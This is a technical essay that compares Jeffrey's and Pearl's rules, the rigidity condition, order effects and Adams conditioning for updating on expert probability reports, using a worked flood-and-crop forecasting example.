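The value that leaves the system's belief unchanged differs between the columns. It is either a final probability of 0.10, which the system already held, or equal likelihoods of 0.50. Jacobs says more generally that we learn nothing from Jeffrey's rule when the input is what we already believed, and nothing from Pearl's rule when the input is uniform.

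A practical test is to ask what number the source would give if it had no evidence about this particular year. A hydrologist would give the river's usual flood rate, so the hydrologist's 30% is a final probability. A source that would say 50% is reporting only the strength of the evidence. Jacobs reports that Goldszmidt and Pearl draw this distinction by describing a final probability as a judgement with "all things considered" and a likelihood as one with "nothing else considered".

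Software can fail this test without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer trains a flood detector on equal numbers of flood years and dry years, which builds in a flood rate of 50%. If the detector is well calibrated on such data, an output of 0.30 means the evidence favours "no flood" by 7 to 3. For a river that floods in 10% of years, the correct credence is then 0.045, so fixing it at 0.30 would be a mistake.

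The two rules can reproduce each other's results. Pearl's method gives Jeffrey's result if the relative likelihoods are the new probabilities divided by the old ones. For a flood this is 0.30/0.10 = 3, and for no flood it is 0.70/0.90 = 0.78, a ratio of 3.86. Jeffrey's rule gives Pearl's result if the probability calculated by Pearl's method is imposed as the final probability. Jacobs credits these conversions to Chan and Darwiche, who say the rules differ in how the source specifies the evidence. A final probability reflects both the strength of the evidence and prior beliefs, whereas a likelihood ratio reflects only the strength of the evidence.

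### Jacobs's account and later work

Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correction, in which we adjust to a new state of affairs, and Pearl's as improvement, in which we factor new evidence into what we already believe. The main example is a disease that 1% of people have. A test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of those without it. Someone reads a result in the dark and is 80% sure that it is positive. A definite positive would put the probability of disease at 15%, and a definite negative at 0.1%. Jeffrey's rule weights these by 0.8 and 0.2 and gives 12%, while Pearl's gives 3%.

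The gap arises because positive results are rare. Before looking, the reader should have given one a probability of only 6%. Likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 raise that to 20%, whereas Jeffrey's rule sets it to 80%. So "80% sure" could mean either a final opinion about the result or a description of how it looked. The gap is even larger in a textbook case that Jacobs reworks, in which a person is 70% sure of having heard a burglar alarm. The probability of a burglary is then 69% by Jeffrey's rule and 2% by Pearl's.

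Jacobs admits that "correction" and "improvement" are vague guidance, and connects correction with surprise. It is more useful to ask whether the hydrologist's 30% already includes the base rate, because the number may be a final probability whether or not it surprises anyone.

When there are several observations, the choice between Pearl's rule and Jeffrey's depends on whether they all concern one case or describe a population. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs and Stein, 2023) considers three tests, two positive and one negative, for a disease with a 5% prevalence. If one person took all three, the system should multiply the likelihoods, as Pearl's rule does, which gives a 64% probability of disease. Jeffrey's rule treats the results as a population in which two thirds of tests are positive, and gives 33%. With 2,000 positives and 1,000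 negatives, Jeffrey's answer stays at 33%, but Pearl's approaches 100%, because one person is far less likely to get that many positives without the disease than with it.

Specialists do not agree on such cases. In *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, Jacobs (2024) reports sending a similar puzzle to about a hundred colleagues in AI and medical statistics. The puzzle left open whether one person had taken all three tests. Of the 17 who replied, several used Pearl's rule and none used Jeffrey's. The test in the puzzle was less accurate, giving false positives for 40% of healthy people. With these figures, Pearl's rule lowers the probability of disease from 5% to 4.3%, while Jeffrey's raises it to 7.3%.

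A second connection between Jeffrey's rule and KL divergence concerns the fit between predictions and data. In the example with two positives out of three, Jacobs and Stein find that the divergence of the predicted test results from the observed ones falls from 0.98 to 0.24. Jacobs had proved that Jeffrey's rule never increases this divergence, and Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, give a shorter proof using facts about expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. *Tomographic Limits of the Petz Recovery Map* (2026) treats repeated Jeffrey updates as an instance of that method, which brings the predictions as close to the data as the model allows. Repeating the update on the same three tests would eventually raise the probability of disease to 73%, the rate at which two thirds of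 tests would come out positive. The original 5% would then no longer matter, because the system would have counted the same data many times. Repeating the flood update, however, changes nothing, because the first pass already sets the credence to exactly 0.30.

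## Checking the rigidity condition

The flood system used Jeffrey conditioning to raise its probability of crop failure to 0.38. This calculation relies on rigidity, which keeps the probability of crop failure at 0.80 if there is a flood and 0.20 if there isn't. Here, rigidity means that the hydrologist's "30%", and whatever it is based on, affects the probability of crop failure only by making a flood more likely.

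### The screening-off condition

Let R stand for the report and anything it reveals about the hydrologist's grounds. A system with a full model of the hydrologist would condition on R. By the law of total probability, its new credence in any proposition X would be

P(X|R) = P(X|F and R) P(F|R) + P(X|not-F and R) P(not-F|R).

If the system trusts the hydrologist, P(F|R) is 0.30. Jeffrey's rule uses the same weights of 0.30 and 0.70 but leaves R out of the other two probabilities. The gap between the two answers is therefore

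P(X|R) − Q(X) = 0.30 × [P(X|F and R) − P(X|F)] + 0.70 × [P(X|not-F and R) − P(X|not-F)].

Both brackets are zero if, once we know whether the river floods, the report doesn't change our probability for X. Statisticians then say that the flood screens off X from the report. The brackets might happen to cancel for a particular X, but Jeffrey's rule matches conditioning for every X only if both brackets are zero for every X.

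Grünwald and Halpern prove that the rigidity condition holds exactly when the expert is equally likely to give the report in every possible situation within the same member of the partition. The hydrologist must be as likely to say "30%" in flood years when the crop fails as in flood years when it survives, and the same must hold for years without a flood.

The Monty Hall puzzle shows why the rigidity condition needs checking. You pick door 1 of three, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. If you condition only on "the car is not behind door 3", doors 1 and 2 each get a probability of 1/2. But this leaves out what you learned from the host's choice of door. He had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, but could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if it was behind door 1. If he chooses at random in that case, he is twice as likely to open door 3 when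 the car is behind door 2 as when it is behind door 1, so door 2 has a probability of 2/3.

Grünwald and Halpern think few nontrivial cases meet the condition for Jeffrey's rule, which is stricter than the one for ordinary conditioning, but they describe a process that does. In the flood example, the hydrologist's evidence determines the chance of a flood, the river then floods or doesn't, and the crop's prospects depend only on whether it floods. Real cases will rarely fit this process exactly, so a designer should also ask how far their case departs from it.

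### A wet spring

Suppose the hydrologist says "30%" after a wet spring and "5%" after any other. A wet spring, W, has a probability of 0.20. It also harms crops even without a flood, because waterlogged roots rot.

| Situation | Probability | Chance of crop failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wet spring, flood | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Wet spring, no flood | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Other spring, flood | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Other spring, no flood | 0.76 | 0.163 |

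These figures are consistent with everything the system believed before. The probability of a flood is still 0.10, and the chance of crop failure without a flood, averaged over all springs, is still 0.20. But when the hydrologist says "30%", the spring has been wet, and the right probability of crop failure is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.52. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.38. The 0.14 difference is 0.70 × (0.40 − 0.20), which comes entirely from years without a flood. If crop insurance costs 0.45 for each unit it pays out, a system that uses 0.38 would decline it, and one that uses 0.52 would buy it.

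Past records could expose the problem even if nobody knew the hydrologist's reasons. Among years without a flood, the hydrologist says "30%" in 31% of the years when the crop fails and 12% of the years when it survives. Checking the system's average forecast would not reveal the problem, because the errors cancel over many years. After a report of "5%", for example, Jeffrey's rule gives a 0.23 chance of crop failure when the right figure is 0.195, yet the system's forecasts still average 0.26, which is correct.

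Now suppose the hydrologist says "30%" after finding a crack in the levee. A crack doesn't affect crops by itself, so 0.38 is nearly right. The system may therefore need different beliefs about the crop even when the same expert gives the same number.

A causal diagram helps to tell such cases apart. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, cites a test under which rigidity holds if the partition blocks every path between what the agent learned and the other propositions. A wet spring leads to the report and also to crop failure by a path that bypasses the flood, whereas the crack leads to crop failure only through the flood.

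Rigidity fails slightly even when the expert's grounds are a crack in the levee, because cracks and wet springs both cause floods. If the levee is cracked and the river still doesn't flood, the spring was probably not wet, so the crop is less likely to fail. Suppose a cracked levee gives a flood probability of 0.60 after a wet spring and 0.225 otherwise, or 0.30 overall. The right probability of crop failure is then 0.373, which differs by 0.007 from the result that assumes rigidity. Few designers would worry about that gap, but it shows that rigidity can fail even if the grounds don't affect crops.

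How you learn something can matter even when you are certain of it. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, imagines that Al and Betty each toss a coin and you learn that at least one landed heads. If you learn only this, from a sign, the probability of two heads is 1/3. If you instead see one coin land heads, without knowing whose it is or seeing the other land, it is 1/2. Yablo concludes that learning a proposition should sometimes change probabilities conditional on it, and develops a non-rigid rule for this. Yablo grants that one could instead treat how you got the news as part of the evidence and condition as usual. That seems simpler for the flood system, which can often ask the hydrologist for an explanation.

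### Repairing the update

If the hydrologist explains that the spring was wet, the system can use a finer partition that divides both "flood" and "no flood" by the kind of spring. It assigns a probability of 0.30 to "wet spring, flood", 0.70 to "wet spring, no flood", and zero to the two dry-spring members. Jeffrey's rule then gives crop failure a probability of 0.52. Rigidity now concerns the chance of crop failure given both the flood and the spring, which the hydrologist's report does not change.

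The system could also ask the hydrologist for the probability of crop failure with and without a flood, given everything the hydrologist knows. Answers of 0.80 and 0.40 again lead to 0.52. But a hydrologist may know little about crops. In that case the system should ask for the hydrologist's evidence and use its own knowledge of crops.

When nobody can ask the expert what a report is based on, the system can model the possible grounds and weight them by probability. If it thinks a wet spring and a cracked levee are equally likely explanations of the report, its probability of crop failure is halfway between 0.52 and 0.373, or about 0.45. This amounts to treating the report as evidence, and it requires the extra probabilities that using a fixed number was supposed to avoid. A designer might reasonably do it only for consequences that matter.

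### Doubts about the source

The best-known objection to rigid updating concerns beliefs about the source itself. It comes from the philosophers Jonathan Weisberg and Jim Pryor, and *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning* (Miller 2016) illustrates it with a story. A father on his way home doesn't know whether his daughter's new bike is green, or whether a colleague was joking about having slipped him a drug that distorts colour vision. At this point the two questions are unrelated. Then he sees the bike, and it looks green. Now evidence that he took the drug should make him less confident that the bike is green. Philosophers call such evidence an undermining defeater because it weakens the support for a belief rather than counting directly against the belief.

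A rigid update on "green" and "not green" can't create this new connection. For example, let F be the proposition that there will be a flood, and let D be the proposition that the hydrologist's river gauge is faulty, with a probability of 0.10. Before the report, D is independent of F, so P(D|F) and P(D|not-F) are both 0.10. A rigid update leaves both unchanged, so D is still independent of F afterward, and Q(F|D) equals Q(F), which is 0.30. If an engineer then finds that the gauge was broken and the forecast worthless, the system will still assign a 30% chance to a flood.

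Miller replies by putting the possible defeater into the partition from the start. The system sets new probabilities for all four combinations of flood and gauge before it applies Jeffrey's rule to anything else.

| | Before the report | Update on flood and no flood only | Update on all four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty gauge, flood | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Faulty gauge, no flood | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
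| Sound gauge, flood | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Sound gauge, no flood | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Probability of a flood if the gauge is faulty | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Both updates put the probability of a flood at 0.30 and leave the probability of a faulty gauge at 0.10. Only the update on all four combinations returns the probability of a flood to 0.10 when the gauge is found to be faulty. It also raises that probability to 0.32 if an inspection finds no fault.

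According to Miller, when an experience directly changes several beliefs, Jeffrey builds the partition from every combination of them. The probabilities of the individual beliefs do not determine the probabilities of the combinations. If a flood has probability 0.30 and a faulty gauge has probability 0.10, the probability of both could be anything from 0 to 0.10. The value of 0.01 in the table comes from a further judgement that a report from a faulty gauge is worthless.

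Weisberg anticipated this reply and agreed that it gives the right results, but objected that it makes the partition too large. A source can go wrong in many ways, and each one doubles the partition, so ten possible faults and the possibility of a flood make 2,048 combinations. More fundamentally, Weisberg objects that an update rule should work out how old beliefs and new evidence combine, whereas here someone has to work that out before applying the rule. Miller answers that no form of conditioning takes a raw experience as its input. Something outside the rule always has to turn an experience, such as the look of a bike, into probabilities, so this can't count against one choice of partition over another.

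That answer is good for perception but weaker for an expert's report, because "the hydrologist said 30%" is already a proposition, and the system can condition on it. Suppose that with a faulty gauge, the hydrologist says "30%" in 20% of years, whether or not the river floods. With a sound gauge, the hydrologist says "30%" in 64% of flood years and 15% of other years. Conditioning on the report then produces the last column of the table, to two decimal places. Ordinary arithmetic therefore provides what Weisberg found missing, though the designer still has to supply the likelihoods.

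Other philosophers disagree about how much the puzzle shows. A reply published in 2024 also attributes the problem to the partition, which should capture the direct effect of the evidence. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that there is any problem for Jeffrey's rule. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, thinks the failure is real. In Gallow's view, neither ordinary nor Jeffrey conditioning covers evidence whose meaning depends on which theory is true, and Gallow proposes a new rule for it. Jeffrey thought his rule correct only where rigidity holds, so he would not apply it here.

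*Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) makes the most useful suggestion for a designer, which is to update particular propositions instead of the whole distribution at once. If rigidity holds for the crop but not for the gauge, the flood system could use Jeffrey's rule for crop failure and handle the gauge separately, provided it records where its 0.30 came from.

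### Rigidity as a default

A designer who knows nothing about the hydrologist's grounds might hope for a general argument that conditional probabilities should stay the same. Such an argument might start from accuracy, the idea that credences should be as close to the truth as possible. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, derive ordinary conditioning from this idea but find that it does not lead to Jeffrey's rule.

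The system scores a table of credences by its squared distance from the truth, which assigns 1 to the cell that describes what actually happens and 0 to the others. It squares the difference between each credence and the true value for that cell, then adds up the squares. Among all tables that assign a flood a credence of 0.30, it chooses the one with the lowest expected score under its old credences.

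The resulting rule adds the same amount to every cell within a member of the partition, whereas Jeffrey's rule multiplies them all by the same factor. If this would make a cell negative, the rule sets that cell to zero and takes the rest of the reduction from the others. In the flood example, both flood cells gain 0.10 and both no-flood cells lose 0.10.

| | Old | Jeffrey's rule | Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule |
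|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, crop fails | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Flood, crop survives | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| No flood, crop fails | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| No flood, crop survives | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Probability of crop failure | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Expected inaccuracy | 0.442 | 0.497 | 0.482 |

The additive rule has the lower expected inaccuracy of the two, but its results are hard to accept. It leaves the probability of crop failure unchanged even though the risk of a flood has tripled. It also lowers the chance that a flood would ruin the crop from 0.80 to 0.60, though nobody has learned anything reassuring about floods. The result also depends on how finely the designer describes the possibilities. If the system distinguishes two ways for a crop to survive a flood, each with an old probability of 0.01, the rule lowers the probability of crop failure to 0.227. Jeffrey's rule gives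 0.38 under either description.

The calculation also evaluates the new table using the system's old 10% credence in a flood, which the report has just replaced. It is therefore a weak argument for preferring the additive rule in the flood case.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew don't claim that their rule is always the right one. If rigidity is a constraint, only Jeffrey's rule is left, but they think the pursuit of accuracy doesn't settle whether to impose rigidity. That seems right. As with the smallest-change argument, the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of measure. Park's *Jeffrey Conditionalization and Value Changes* defends rigid updating on grounds of accuracy, but relies on a newly defined accuracy function. Using this argument for the flood system requires accepting that function.

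People may keep conditional probabilities roughly fixed without being told to. Psychologists tested this with Jeffrey's candlelit cloth and two other scenarios, one where fixed conditionals seemed justified and one where they did not. Participants' estimates roughly conformed to Jeffrey's principle, and repeating the second experiment online with 330 people gave similar results. These results are evidence about how people reason, but a designer can't use them to find out why the hydrologist said "30%".

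### Conditioning in a larger space

Superconditioning, which means conditioning on a proposition added to the model, can reproduce a rigid update. Huttegger notes that, for a single update and a finite number of possibilities, this works whenever the update leaves every zero probability at zero. Jeffrey's table and the additive table above both pass this very weak test, but the additive rule can fail it in other cases because it can raise a cell from zero.

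In the wet-spring case, an update can pass even Huttegger's stricter test, that the prior must be a weighted average of the possible posteriors, and still leave the system with the wrong probability of crop failure. Jeffrey's rule gives one table after "30%" and another after "5%". The average of the two, weighted by 0.20 and 0.80, is exactly the original table, so the update passes. But the system hasn't conditioned on the wet spring, and its probability of crop failure is still 0.38 when it should be 0.52.

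Huttegger describes a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms that fits the situation well. An automaton conditions on propositions in its machine language, but its engineer can read only a higher level, where the probabilities seem to shift for no stated reason. The flood system is in the engineer's position. The hydrologist may have conditioned correctly on rainfall, but the system receives only the 30%. Grünwald and Halpern's test is more useful here because it starts from a larger model that includes how the expert's reports come about.

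### Rigid updates that still go wrong

Trpin argues that Jeffrey's rule can mislead even when rigidity holds. Freya, a microbiologist, has a sample of either strain A or strain B and thinks the two equally likely. A characteristic appears in 75% of the parts of a strain A sample and in every part of a strain B sample. Freya inspects 40 parts with a poor instrument, and each time she ends up 70% sure that the characteristic is present. Her credence in strain A is 0.60 after one Jeffrey update and about 0.99 after 40, even though the sample is strain B.

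This happens because 70% is closer to the figure expected under strain A than to the one expected under strain B. Freya's prior hardly matters, since two updates would have lowered even a credence of 0.99 in strain B to 0.53. If her certainty is the same at every update and lies between 75% and 100%, the true strain ends up with the higher credence only if that certainty exceeds 87.5%.

Trpin calls Freya's evidence non-misleading because she always thinks the characteristic more likely present than absent, and it is present. But before her first inspection, her probability that it is present should have been 0.875, the average of 0.75 and 1, so an inspection that leaves her at 0.70 moves her away from the truth. If 0.70 is really her final opinion, the reading was misleading, and it isn't surprising that 40 such readings lead to a false conclusion.

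The 70% more naturally describes how each part looked, with Freya's other knowledge set aside. If so, it is a likelihood, and Pearl's method applies. Each reading has a probability of 0.70 under strain B and 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60 under strain A. Forty readings multiply the odds in favour of strain B by (7/6)^40, or about 480, and Freya ends up 99.8% sure of the right strain. Trpin's example therefore shows that an update can go wrong even when rigidity holds, if the partition's new probabilities are wrong or mean something other than the update assumes.

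### Questions to ask before trusting rigidity

- Why does the expert give this number? If the reason could affect the crop without a flood, the system should update on the reason as well.
- If the river doesn't flood after all, does the expert know of any other reason to expect a bad harvest? A hydrologist who has seen a wet spring would say yes. This question is easier to answer than a request for conditional probabilities.
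- Do past reports predict harvests among years with the same flood outcome? If they do, the flood does not screen off the crop from the report.
- What could later discredit the report? The system should either include those possibilities in the partition or store the report and its old credence, so that it can withdraw the update.
- Would a failure of rigidity change a decision? Suppose the chance of crop failure with a flood is firmly 0.80, but without one it could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the hydrologist's grounds. The overall probability of crop failure is then between 0.31 and 0.52. If insurance costs 0.60 per unit of cover, the system should decline it in any case. If it costs 0.45, someone should call the hydrologist.

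## Handling repeated, conflicting and conditional reports

While a flood system is deployed, the hydrologist may revise the forecast, an agronomist may report on the crop, and river gauges will keep sending readings. The system can use Jeffrey conditioning to handle each report separately, but the final probabilities may depend on the order in which the reports arrive.

### Several reports on one proposition

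Suppose the hydrologist says 30% in March and 45% in April. After the April update, the probability of crop failure is 0.80 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.47. This is the same as if the March report had never arrived, because the March update did not change the conditional probabilities, 0.80 and 0.20.

Roussos gives the example of an expert who puts the chance of rain at 40% and later revises it to 30%. A listener who still trusts the expert should then also put it at 30%.

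When two hydrologists disagree, the system would still adopt the last number it received, which is not what we want. Roussos traces the problem to the model of deference, which treats all experts as the same expert. One possible fix, which Roussos credits to a talk by the philosopher James Joyce, is to rank the experts and adopt only the highest-ranked expert's number. The system then has to remember who supplied its current number, so that a lower-ranked source cannot overwrite it. That would work for a national flood agency and a local newspaper, but two equally good hydrologists cannot be ranked this way, so the system must treat their reports as evidence or average them.

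The result of averaging can also depend on the order of the reports. A system that starts at 10% and moves halfway towards each report ends at 40% if it receives 30% first and 60% second, but at 32.5% in the reverse order. According to *Weighted averaging, Jeffrey conditioning*, the philosopher Katie Steele considered combining weighted averaging with Jeffrey conditioning and rejected both because of such order effects. Averaging all the numbers in one step avoids the problem in this example.

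### Reports on two linked propositions

Now suppose the hydrologist says 30% for a flood and an agronomist says 50% for crop failure. The two numbers are compatible, but imposing one changes the other. Once the system has set the flood at 0.30, crop failure is at 0.38. To raise it to 0.50, Jeffrey's rule multiplies both "crop fails" cells by 0.50/0.38 and both "crop survives" cells by 0.50/0.62. Most of the flood probability is in the "crop fails" column, so the probability of a flood rises to 0.364. If the system applies the agronomist's number first, the flood ends at 0.30 and crop failure rises to 0.567.

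| | Flood report, then crop report | Crop report, then flood report | Both reports satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, crop fails | 0.316 | 0.276 | 0.267 |
| Flood, crop survives | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| No flood, crop fails | 0.184 | 0.291 | 0.233 |
| No flood, crop survives | 0.452 | 0.409 | 0.467 |
| Probability of a flood | 0.364 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Probability of crop failure | 0.500 | 0.567 | 0.500 |

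The last column comes from repeating the two steps. When each round ends with the crop report, the probability of a flood approaches 0.30, going from 0.364 after the first round to 0.318, 0.305 and then 0.301. Statisticians call this procedure iterative proportional fitting. It converges to the same table whichever report comes first, and that table has the smallest KL divergence from the original of all the tables that satisfy both reports.

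The procedure preserves the odds ratio, which measures the strength of the link between flood and crop failure. In the original table, the odds of crop failure are 4 to 1 with a flood and 1 to 4 without one, so the odds ratio is 4 divided by 1/4, or 16. In terms of the table's four cells, this is (0.08 × 0.72)/(0.02 × 0.18). Each step multiplies a whole row or column by some factor. That factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. The final table therefore also has an odds ratio of 16.

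But the conditional probabilities do change. The probability of crop failure rises from 0.80 to 0.889 if there is a flood, and from 0.20 to 0.333 if there isn't. The odds double in both cases. This makes sense if the agronomist has seen something like a pest, which makes failure more likely in any year, but less sense if the agronomist's reason concerns only flooded fields.

The procedure also assumes that the agronomist had allowed for a 30% chance of a flood. An agronomist who gave a 50% chance of crop failure while still assuming a 10% chance of a flood must think the crop is in much worse condition. To raise the probability of crop failure from 26% to 50% without changing the flood risk, the system has to multiply the odds of crop failure by about 3.3 in both rows. Raising the flood risk to 30% then raises the probability of crop failure to about 60%. So the system should find out what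 flood risk the agronomist assumed before fitting both numbers.

### Whether order should matter

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether order dependence is a defect in Jeffrey's rule. Diaconis and Zabell found that two updates give the same result in either order if and only if each leaves the other partition's probabilities unchanged. The flood and crop reports don't meet this condition, since the flood report alone raises the probability of crop failure from 0.26 to 0.38.

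Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, thinks that people who find this troubling hold two principles. The first is that the same new learning should lead to the same final beliefs in either order, which Wagner accepts. The second is that we should represent the same new learning by the same final probabilities. Wagner calls the second "profoundly mistaken", because a final probability also reflects everything the person believed before. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had made this point to Jeffrey in letters in the late 1950s.

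In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field showed how to represent the new learning alone, using Bayes factors, the factors by which odds change. The hydrologist's report multiplies the odds of a flood by 3.86, and the agronomist's, coming second, multiplies the odds of crop failure by 1.63. If the system applies these two factors in the opposite order, it gets the same table, with a flood probability of 0.364, because multiplication doesn't depend on order.

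Field's method removes the order effect, but the resulting probabilities don't match both reported numbers. It also requires the factor by which each report multiplies the odds, which can't be calculated from "50%" without the probability the agronomist started from. If the agronomist had spoken first, the same report would have raised the probability of crop failure from 0.26 to 0.50, multiplying the odds by 2.85.

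Wagner found a mistake in Jeffrey's attempt to simplify Field's method by using ratios of new to old probabilities in place of ratios of odds. In the flood case, the agronomist's report multiplies the probability of crop failure by 1.316 and that of survival by 0.806. If the system applies those multipliers to the original table, the probabilities add up to 0.94 instead of 1. Jeffrey's remedy, rescaling the table, gives the right answer, but he never discussed the error in print.

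Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that Field's factors give the wrong result when an experience is repeated. A person who glances at the same cloth many times, and applies the same factor each time, becomes nearly certain of its colour without learning anything new. Wagner replies that Field's mathematics doesn't depend on tying the factors to physical stimuli, so a repeated glance need not have the same factor. The flood system could make the error Garber describes if it received duplicate messages. If the hydrologist's report arrives through two data feeds and the system multiplies its odds by 3.86 each time, its credence in a flood rises to 0.62. A third copy raises it to 0.86. If the system instead sets its credence to 0.30 each time, it stays at 0.30 however many copies arrive.

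Frank Döring's 1999 example raises a different difficulty. Two people glimpse a shirt under neon light, and it looks the same bluish green to both. The first, who was nearly sure that the shirt was blue, becomes less confident that it is. The second, who was nearly sure that it wasn't, becomes more confident that it is blue. The same experience therefore gives them Bayes factors that point in opposite directions. Expert reports have the same effect on systems that defer to the expert. A report of "30%" raises the credence of a system that starts at 0.10 and lowers that of one that starts at 0.60, so a single fixed Bayes factor cannot represent the report for both.

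But Döring also gives a case where order clearly should not matter. An investigator works out where a bomb went off in an aeroplane by noting which rows of seats are intact, and the answer should not depend on which row the investigator notices first.

Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defends Jeffrey's rule by arguing that reversing the order of the probabilities does not reverse the order of the experiences behind them. A glimpse that moves your probability from 0.38 to 0.50 is not the same experience as one that moves it from 0.26 to 0.50. Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, replies that this defense relocates the problem without solving it, because if the experiences commute but the probabilities do not, the rule takes the wrong kind of input.

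Lange's defence is even weaker for expert reports. The agronomist can say the same words before or after the hydrologist speaks, so the same inputs can arrive in either order. Roussos accepts that the result of deferring to experts one after another may therefore depend on the order.

The designer doesn't have to settle the general dispute. If the second expert knew about the first report and took it into account, the system can use the second number as its final probability. If the experts worked separately, the order in which their reports arrived should not affect the system's answer.

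### Reports that no table can satisfy

Suppose the hydrologist puts the probability of a flood at 30%, while an insurer puts the probability of a flood that ruins the crop at 35%. No set of probabilities can satisfy both, because a flood that ruins the crop is still a flood. If the system keeps updating on the two reports in turn, its probability of a flood ends up switching between 30% and 35%. Its probability of a flood that spares the crop shrinks towards zero, so it becomes almost certain that any flood would ruin the crop, which neither expert said.

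Zeros in the old table can also make compatible reports impossible to satisfy. If the system is certain that every flood ruins the crop, it cannot accept both 60% for a flood and 50% for crop failure. Jeffrey's rule only multiplies cells, so it cannot raise a zero. A program should therefore check whether a solution exists before fitting. With precise probabilities for a list of propositions, this check is a standard linear programming problem, though it gets large when there are many propositions.

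If no solution exists, it is best to ask the experts first, since one of them may have misunderstood the question or mistyped a number. If they stand by their figures, the system has to relax at least one figure.

The system might replace each number with a range. Roussos describes two ways to proceed when the ranges overlap. The system can pick one value from the overlap, or it can kethe whole overlap and run Jeffrey's rule for every value in it. If the ranges for the probability of a flood overlap between 0.50 and 0.60, for instance, the probability of crop failure lies between 0.50 and 0.56. The second way represents the experts' reports more faithfully, but the system then needs a rule for making decisions with ranges.

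Another way is to trust each report only partly. Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, distinguishes how probable a statement is from how much a learner trusts it, and classes Jeffrey's rule as an update with full trust. A simple update with partial trust mixes the old table with the fully updated one. With half trust in the hydrologist, the probability of a flood rises from 0.10 to 0.20 and that of crop failure from 0.26 to 0.32. Applying the same report again with half trust would raise the probability of a flood to 0.25, three quarters of the way to the hydrologist's 0.30, so duplicates matter here too.

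Partial updates made one after another can still depend on order. The system can avoid this by considering all the reports at once and choosing the table with the lowest total penalty. Suppose the penalty is the KL divergence from the original table plus ten times the divergence from each reported probability. The system then assigns a probability of 0.31 to a flood and 0.30 to a flood that ruins the crop, which leaves about 0.01 for a flood that spares it. The original 10% pulls both numbers down. The weight of ten is arbitrary here, and a designer should have some reason for the weight they choose, such as the experts' past accuracy.

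### Conditional reports

Experts often give conditional probabilities. An agronomist may know how a crop copes with standing water but have no opinion about whether the river will flood. Suppose the system has adopted the hydrologist's 30% probability of a flood, and the agronomist now says, "If it floods, there's a 90% chance the crop will fail."

Adams conditioning, the rule Chloe used when she read the genetics journal, handles this kind of report without changing the probability of a flood. If y is the reported probability of C given F, the new probability of any proposition X is

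Q(X) = P(X|F and C) × y × P(F) + P(X|F and not-C) × (1 − y) × P(F) + P(X|not-F) × P(not-F).

With y = 0.90, the flood row changes from 0.24 and 0.06 to 0.27 and 0.03. The other row stays the same, so the probability of crop failure rises from 0.38 to 0.41. Jeffrey's rule gives the same result if we apply it to three possibilities, "flood and crop fails", "flood and crop survives" and "no flood", with new probabilities of 0.27, 0.03 and 0.70.

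Roussos illustrates the rule with a patient, Eva, whose family history gives her about a 4% lifetime chance of ovarian cancer. A mutation of the BRCA2 gene, which one person in a thousand carries, makes the disease more likely. While Eva waits for her test result, a doctor tells her that carriers have a risk of around 23%, and that her own risk stays the same if she tests negative. She has learned nothing about whether she carries the mutation, so her probability of carrying it stays at 0.001. Her overall risk becomes 0.001 × 0.23 + 0.999 × 0.04 = 0.0402, almost unchanged. But if the test is positive, she will now know to raise it to 0.23. Roussos adds that a real patient probably had no conditional probability before the conversation, so the doctor is supplying one rather than correcting one.

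Adams conditioning is right only if the report has no bearing on the condition. It also requires a form of rigidity: probabilities given each combination of flood and crop must stay the same. Roussos reports that Dietrich, List and Bradley have proved that, when both requirements hold, Adams conditioning is the only rule that adopts the expert's number and leaves unchanged whatever the report does not cover.

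Minimising KL divergence gives a different answer. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed this in 1981 with the story of Private Judy Benjamin, who is lost on a training exercise. She gives probability 1/2 to being in Blue territory and 1/4 to each of two parts of Red territory, the headquarters area and the second company's area. She then learns by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters area. Minimising KL divergence raises her probability of being in Blue territory from 0.50 to 0.533, even though the message seems to give no information about which territory she is in.

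The same thing happens to the flood system. Suppose the agronomist says that the crop has a 50% chance of failing in a flood, where the system had 80%. Minimising KL divergence lowers the probability of a flood from 0.30 to 0.255. Changing the conditional probabilities given a flood adds to the divergence in proportion to the probability of a flood, so the minimiser offsets part of this increase by making a flood less likely. In general, if D is the divergence between the new and old conditional distributions, the procedure multiplies the odds of the condition by e^(−D). D is positive for any change, so even a report that the crop is more likely to fail in a flood would lower the probability of a flood.

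An agronomist's remark could bear on the flood risk, for example if the agronomist is hopeful about the crop because the river is low. But the system should learn that from the agronomist, not from its measure of distance. To fix this, the system can hold the probability of a flood at 0.30 as a second constraint. Minimising KL divergence then gives the same result as Adams conditioning.

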